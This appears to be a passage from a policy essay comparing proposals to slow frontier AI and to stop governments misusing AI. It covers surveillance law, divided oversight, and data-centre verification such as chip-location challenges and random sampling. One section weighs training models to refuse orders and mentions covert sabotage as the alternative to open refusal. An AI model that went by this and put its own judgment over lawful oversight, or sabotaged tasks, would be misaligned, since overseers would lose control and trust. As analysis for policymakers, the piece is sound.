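In a plan written in 2024 and posted online in 2025, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University proposes an American-led partnership that would bring allied governments and companies into one project. He considers making decisions by consensus, by giving each country a vote, or by weighting votes by contribution. Any of these could produce deadlock or leave the United States outvoted, so he thinks Washington would more likely make the decisions itself after informing or consulting the others.

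Belfield expects allies to have influence anyway, because they could withdraw. Companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea supply chips or the machines and materials for making them. But the data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. A country that left after the data centres were running could withhold future chips, but it couldn't take back the model it had helped to pay for.

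Belfield argues that having several decision-makers would make abuse less likely, but those with only a right to be consulted couldn't refuse. His plan would leave perhaps one frontier project instead of about four, which brings it closer than the other proposals to giving a single government exclusive access, with its allies as junior partners.

His ideas for monitoring are less intrusive. An auditor could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in large data centres. If a chip failed to answer in time, it might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but nothing about the work it was doing. In the same paper, he also foresees inspections and eventually official approval before each frontier training run, from which the government would learn much more.

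The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Peter Barnett works, proposes an international agreement built around the United States and China. Its limits on training, chips and research resemble Barnett's, and would last until people can develop more advanced AI without catastrophic risk. Members would check one another, and none could go ahead on everyone's behalf the way Washington would in Belfield's partnership. The agreement would therefore spread power between governments but concentrate it within each country, because each government would have to watch its own chips and researchers closely enough to satisfy foreign inspectors.

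Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing AI development. In September President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. President Xi Jinping visited him that week, and the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline may help in an emergency, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds.

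China's accusation that pacing would protect an American monopoly, which Alberto quotes from the *Global Times*, has some basis. Amodei wrote that pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". He would combine it with controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, limits on China's remote use of data centres, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on another model's answers). To Beijing, this looks like a general slowdown with an additional one imposed only on China. Amodei would reply that an authoritarian state must not build the most powerful AI first, but that argument gives only Americans a reason to accept the plan.

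Ro Khanna, the leading Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for a more limited agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". It would leave both countries freer to build AI, so it would do less to slow development.

### Five questions about each proposal

| Proposal | Whom does it bind? | Who decides? | Is the state exempt? | What monitoring does it need? | How does it end? |
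|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Labs training models stronger than GPT-4 | Labs, or governments if labs refuse | Not mentioned | Outside verification, by an unnamed body | After at least six months; nobody named to end it |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Frontier companies | Companies together, with government help | Depends on any deal with China | Embedded evaluators | No date; he hopes for an extra year or two |
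| White House accord | Six signatories, voluntarily | Each company | The four layers cover companies only | Internal teams and an outside auditor | No date; may become law |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | AI developers | A court, at the government's request | Unclear | Evaluators without licences | Unclear |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Frontier companies | Regulators | No principle on government use | Risk reports, official tests and embedded evaluators | 60 to 90 days per model, extendable; blocks last until safety improves |
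| Sanders–Casar bill | Any "person or entity" | A new department | Not mentioned in the sponsors' summary | Plans filed in advance; checks throughout a model's life | Pause ends when the department is ready; ban is permanent |
| Allied partnership | Anyone who needs the best chips | The US government, after consulting allies and firms | The state leads the project | Chip registers, usage reports and inspections | Absorbs remaining projects, then seeks deals with adversaries |
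| MIRI's agreement | Member countries and their developers | Governments jointly | Members check each other | Tracking of chips, training and research | When people can build advanced AI safely |

The accord and Amodei's September plan leave most decisions with leading firms. The 2023 letter would have done the same if the labs had complied. Amodei's November principles, the Sanders–Casar bill and the allied partnership move decisions to the US executive branch. The leaked draft would have spread power the most within the United States, by dividing decisions between officials and judges. Only MIRI's agreement would divide control between rival governments.

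Rejecting all of these proposals also favours companies, which then choose their own pace, and officials, who can still intervene using whatever export or procurement laws already exist.

### What about the armed forces?

Most of the proposals barely address military use, although a military exemption could leave a government with far better AI than its citizens have. The accord's four layers concern what companies check, and none restricts how a government customer uses a model. Palantir, which sells software to American defence and intelligence agencies, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign the accord.

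Amodei's November principles would apply to frontier companies, so they would presumably cover models those companies build for the Pentagon, unless Congress exempted those models. Officials would then be testing models that their colleagues wanted to use, and might find it hard to reject them.

Military advantage is one attraction of Belfield's partnership. He compares the partnership to the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft that several allies paid to develop, and expects the United States to get the greatest defence benefit. MIRI's plan depends on countries checking each other, so a secret military project would defeat its purpose, and inspectors would need a way to look for one.

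The wording of the Sanders–Casar bill could accidentally exempt the federal government. American courts normally presume that the word "person" in a law doesn't include the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. The Supreme Court applied that rule to the Postal Service in 2019. Adding "or entity" might not overcome it. The sponsors' summary gives overthrowing the American government as an example of what a forbidden system might do, but doesn't mention helping that government overpower its citizens. Congress could settle the question by naming federal agencies and their contractors in the ban. Enforcing the ban against the Pentagon would still be difficult, because the new department would answer to the same president who commands the armed forces.

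## What could stop a government from misusing the AI it controls?

A slowdown law mostly binds companies. The officials who enforce it, and the soldiers and police who use AI, need separate limits. These limits could come from surveillance law, dividing control of AI among institutions that don't all answer to one person, training models to refuse some orders, and inspections that stay inside data centres. A determined leader could remove any of these safeguards, but some would take longer than others.

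### Demanding data and buying it

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to search. However, the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that a person has "no legitimate expectation of privacy" in information voluntarily given to third parties, as Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026) explains. This third-party doctrine matters more now than when the third party was a phone company with a list of dialled numbers, because banks, phone carriers and app makers hold records of most people's daily lives and AI can link those records.

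The Court has since narrowed the doctrine for phone locations. In 2018 it ruled that police conduct a search when they get days or months of location records from a phone carrier. On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it applied the same rule to a few hours of data, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Police had identified a bank robber by using a warrant to ask Google which phones were near the crime. The government argued that he had shared his location voluntarily. Justice Elena Kagan answered that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The justices left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid, the law firm Paul, Weiss notes.

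Before the ruling, Dwarkesh wrote that Americans had no Fourth Amendment protection for data they share with a bank, phone carrier or email provider. That is now clearly wrong for phone location data, but still roughly right for bank records.

Police demanded the data in *Chatrie*, but agencies can also buy it. FBI Director Kash Patel has confirmed that his bureau buys Americans' location data, according to a Senate speech in the Congressional Record (2026). The speech also lists the Pentagon and the immigration and border agencies as buyers. When a broker sells the data willingly, government lawyers can argue that no search took place.

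Foreign intelligence law has a similar gap. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports 349,823 targets in 2025. Messages that Americans send to a target go into the same database, and the FBI can search it for those Americans without a warrant. It made 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The fall since 2022 suggests that internal approval rules, which Congress wrote into law in 2024, can restrain an agency even without a judge. But these are the government's own figures, and the intelligence director's office described the increase of about a third in 2025 as slight.

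Intelligence officials say a warrant requirement would make the programme less effective. Stewart Baker, a former top lawyer at the NSA, told Congress that demanding a separate warrant for information the agencies already have would be a mistake, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the SAFE Act, a compromise bill from one Republican and one Democratic senator, would close the data-broker loophole and let agents run searches freely, but require court approval to read what an American wrote, except in emergencies. Agents could still find out at once whether a suspect had been in touch with a target.

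Judges also disagree about whether these searches require a warrant. A federal court in New York was the first to require one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*, and the case went to appeal. The special court that supervises Section 702 has rejected the argument that a warrant is needed, Brookings notes.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continued because existing court approvals last until 17 March 2027. In November the director of national intelligence testified that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Six days before the law expired, two Republican committee chairmen urged the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap, according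 to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Letting a surveillance law expire is therefore a safeguard that takes effect slowly, and a president may try to get around it.

### Secret readings of public laws

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents that exposed the agency's mass collection of phone records. The records listed who had called whom and when, but not what people said. Dwarkesh explains that government lawyers had argued all the records were "relevant" under the Patriot Act of 2001 because some might prove useful in a future investigation. The surveillance court, which met in secret and heard only the government's side, had accepted this argument since 2006.

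The statute was public, but almost nobody outside the government knew how officials interpreted it. After the leak, an appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the statute had never authorised the programme, and Congress voted to end bulk collection the next month. Courts and legislators stopped the abuse, but only after nine years and because one insider broke the law. An agency that replaced its analysts and contractors with AI would have fewer people who could leak as Snowden did. A June 2026 bill would give Pentagon staff confidential and anonymous ways to report AI misuse, according to MeriTalk, but that only helps if there are still staff who can see the misuse.

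A promise to use AI only for lawful purposes, like the one the Pentagon wanted in its contract with Anthropic, gives the public little protection unless people can find out what officials consider lawful. Some of the relevant court rulings are secret. According to the Senate speech in the Congressional Record, the surveillance court found major compliance problems with Section 702 in March 2026. The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked the administration to publish the court's order within 15 days, but it was still secret in early December. Congress could require agencies to publish their legal interpretations. Publishing an interpretation that covers everyone's phone records would not warn any particular target, although officials would object to the requirement on those grounds.

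### Military AI and European law

Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would bar the Pentagon from using AI for domestic mass surveillance or to launch nuclear weapons, according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). She said in June that she expected the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill to include it (NOTUS, *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*). The House and Senate were still negotiating the final bill in mid-November.

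How much such bans prevent depends on their wording. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee would stop the Pentagon from spending money on AI for domestic surveillance "that would require a warrant". If buying data doesn't require a warrant, the amendment would still let the military use AI to analyse whatever it bought.

European law restricts police more than intelligence agencies. The EU's AI Act bans face-recognition databases built by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet. It lets police use live face recognition in public only for listed purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally only after a judge or independent authority approves. But the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor runs them. The Act applies again if police use such a system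 for ordinary crime, so a government has an incentive to describe protesters as a security threat. An amendment in force since July 2026 also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include many police tools, until at least December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Other European law covers part of the gap. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that a government can't escape EU law just by invoking national security when it orders phone companies to keep everyone's records. The government must face a genuine and serious threat, put a time limit on the order and allow an independent review. The ruling doesn't cover surveillance that agencies carry out with their own equipment. EU law is harder to remove than an American statute because no national leader can repeal it alone, but a leader could disobey it.

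### Dividing control

Leicht expects governments to take charge of frontier AI regardless of what anyone says, so he wants to divide that authority between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outsiders. He hopes this would let officials who panic after an incident act without leaving all the power in one place.

A civilian agency with its own right to test models could challenge an intelligence agency that wanted to keep a model secret, but both agencies answer to the president. In spring 2026, President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, to briefly lead the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Under the House's bill to renew Section 702, that office would have reviewed every FBI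 search for an American's data. Splitting power within the executive can correct one agency's mistakes, but it does little against a president who appoints loyalists to run both agencies.

Congress is more independent, particularly now that Democrats, who won both chambers in November, plan to investigate federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A simple majority can issue subpoenas, but new legal limits are harder to pass because the president can veto them. To override a veto, Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate than they have.

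Congress's existing oversight of military AI has a large gap. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but not until January 2028, and the requirement covers only systems with at least 500 users a year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) warn in *The NDAA* that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users. A system that let ten people command a drone army would be exempt, although it would be far more useful in a coup than an office assistant with 10,000 users. The act's rule on autonomous weapons works better. Whenever the Pentagon waives its normal review of such a weapon, it must tell Congress within 30 days and explain why in an unclassified notice.

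Legislators and judges would also need AI of their own to keep up. Suppose an AI agent could check the reasons for each FBI search at a cost of $4, the most that Lermen and colleagues' agent cost per profile. Checking all 7,413 searches from 2025 would then cost about $30,000. The obstacle is access rather than money, because reviewers would need the classified records and secure computers to analyse them, and the executive controls both. Courts, legislatures and opposition parties could each have a protected budget and choose their own supplier, so that the government couldn't cut them off or tamper with their models. This would help them find abuses, but they would still depend on others to act on what they found.

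Outside evaluators currently focus on developers. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require companies that train frontier models to submit to independent verification (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). An evaluator who tests a model at the company can't see what a ministry later does with it. To check state users as well, evaluators would need security clearances, a record of officials' requests that the officials couldn't alter, and the right to report to a court or legislature without permission.

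Evaluators would also need protection from dismissal. In January 2025 Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within. He also removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it with too few members to function. Evaluators appointed and paid by Congress or the courts might stay in their jobs longer.

All of these arrangements need institutions that are already independent. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose checks and balances between people, the state, companies and AI systems, but acknowledge that these depend on a political system "capable of distributing power". In China, a second agency or a new evaluator would answer to the Communist Party, just as the first agency does.

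### Models that refuse orders

People have sometimes prevented disasters by refusing orders, and developers could train models to refuse repressive ones. A model trained this way would restore part of the check that disappears when machines replace soldiers, and it would not be vulnerable to bribes or threats against family, as a soldier can be. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei considers AI-powered domestic mass surveillance and propaganda entirely illegitimate.

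An elected official could fairly object that this gives a company a veto, as Pentagon officials did about Anthropic's terms. Dwarkesh favours models with a robust sense of morality, but admits that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment" and asks who should decide what those models believe.

Copies of a model also tend to behave alike, so they are more likely than people to all obey or all refuse an order. Suppose 100 guards each have a 10 percent chance of refusing to shoot protesters, and each decides independently. The chance that nobody refuses is about one in 38,000 (0.9¹⁰⁰). If 100 copies of one model replaced them, and all made the same choice with the same odds, there would be a 90 percent chance that none refused and a 10 percent chance that all did. A unanimous refusal could be disastrous if the order was lawful and urgent. Real guards influence each other, so the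 actual difference is smaller. A government would still get more varied judgement by using several different models.

Dwarkesh likes Amodei's idea that companies should write different principles for their models and let users choose. That suits private customers, but a repressive government would choose the most obedient model. If no company offered one, the government could retrain an open-weight model.

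A model may also be unable to tell what its work is for. Describing the people in a photograph is harmless in a newsroom but dangerous if the secret police are asking. An official could hide the purpose of a task by splitting it into innocent-looking steps, or could falsely claim to have a warrant. Current models don't reliably refuse even when the purpose is clear, since ChatGPT helped with most of Hussain's plainly worded surveillance requests. Refusal would therefore do little to stop routine surveillance. It might do more when a government needs the best model and the order is unmistakable, such as an order to fire on an unarmed crowd.

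A legislature could reduce the veto problem by listing a few orders that any model in government service must refuse. The model would stop and report its refusal instead of secretly sabotaging the task, so officials could take the dispute to a court. But Dwarkesh thinks it very dangerous for governments to dictate AI's values, and legislators who can require refusals could later use the same power to forbid them. The American executive is already leaning towards requiring AI to obey. In June the president issued a memorandum telling the Pentagon to update its autonomous weapons policy and ensure that its AI systems "respect the chain of command", according to Basumallik and colleagues.

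### Checking data centres without reading messages

To enforce a limit on training, inspectors need to know where the chips are, how many are being used together and for how long, but not what anyone asked a chatbot.

Chips can help to prove where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

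Maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, but the reply contains no information about what the chip is computing. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia announced in November that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips.

Knowing what the chips are doing is harder. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering users takes smaller groups of chips. Inspectors could therefore learn a lot from network traffic and electricity use without reading any content. Yo Shavit, whose warning about policing personal computers Howard quoted, proposed a design in which chips would also occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would later have to show inspectors a training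 record that matched the fingerprints.

Inspectors could catch a forbidden run by checking a random sample of a site's chips instead of every chip. If the run used 10 percent of the chips, and checking any one of those reliably revealed it, 50 random checks would catch it 99.5 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). If it used only 1 percent, 50 checks would catch it 39 percent of the time, and 500 checks 99 percent of the time.

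These methods suit a short slowdown aimed at the largest data centres, but they would work less well as the forbidden training runs got smaller. In newer training methods, models practise tasks and learn from the results. This looks much like serving customers, so inspectors might ask to see more. A law could prevent this from becoming surveillance by setting a minimum cluster size for inspections and forbidding inspectors to collect users' messages. Each government in an international agreement would have reason to support such limits, because it wouldn't want foreigners reading its secrets.

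Technical checks also need officials who will act on them. According to New York Times reporting summarised by Lau and colleagues, Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of smuggling chips to China, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case moved to the Justice Department. The department says it followed proper procedure.

Limits on training would not stop a government from using a finished model against its own people. To detect such misuse, evaluators would have to examine the government's requests to the model, which is much less intrusive than examining everyone's.

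### What would still work under a monopoly

| Safeguard | Who could remove it | If one leader controlled the state and its AI | Combined with a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on surveillance and data purchases | Legislators, or officials through a secret interpretation | Courts could no longer enforce them | Legislators could put them in the same law |
| Separate agencies | The president | Loyalists would run both | Useful for dividing testing from enforcement |
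| AI for courts, legislatures and opposition | Whoever controls their budgets and access to records | The leader could cut them off | Extra time would help them catch up |
| Evaluators of state users | Whoever can dismiss them | They would lose access | The same evaluators could check companies |
| Models that refuse | Developers, or anyone able to retrain or replace the model | Might work briefly | Extra time would allow better testing |
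| Data-centre checks | The host government | Only foreign inspectors could remain independent | Necessary for a binding limit on training |

Most of these safeguards work only while power is still divided. Refusal is a partial exception, because a model trained before a takeover could refuse to help without waiting for a court or legislature to act. That would give the public some time, until technicians loyal to the leader retrained the model. Foreign inspectors could also report misuse, but a leader could expel them.

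Every safeguard in the table is compatible with a slowdown. However, a slowdown that left only one or two suppliers would make refusal less useful because, although officials would have fewer models to choose from, the models' judgement would also be less varied. The order in which legislators acted would matter more. If they gave regulators power over companies first and promised limits on the state later, the government would have little reason to accept those limits. Legislators could instead link the two, so that the regulator's power to block a model expired whenever the limits on government surveillance did.
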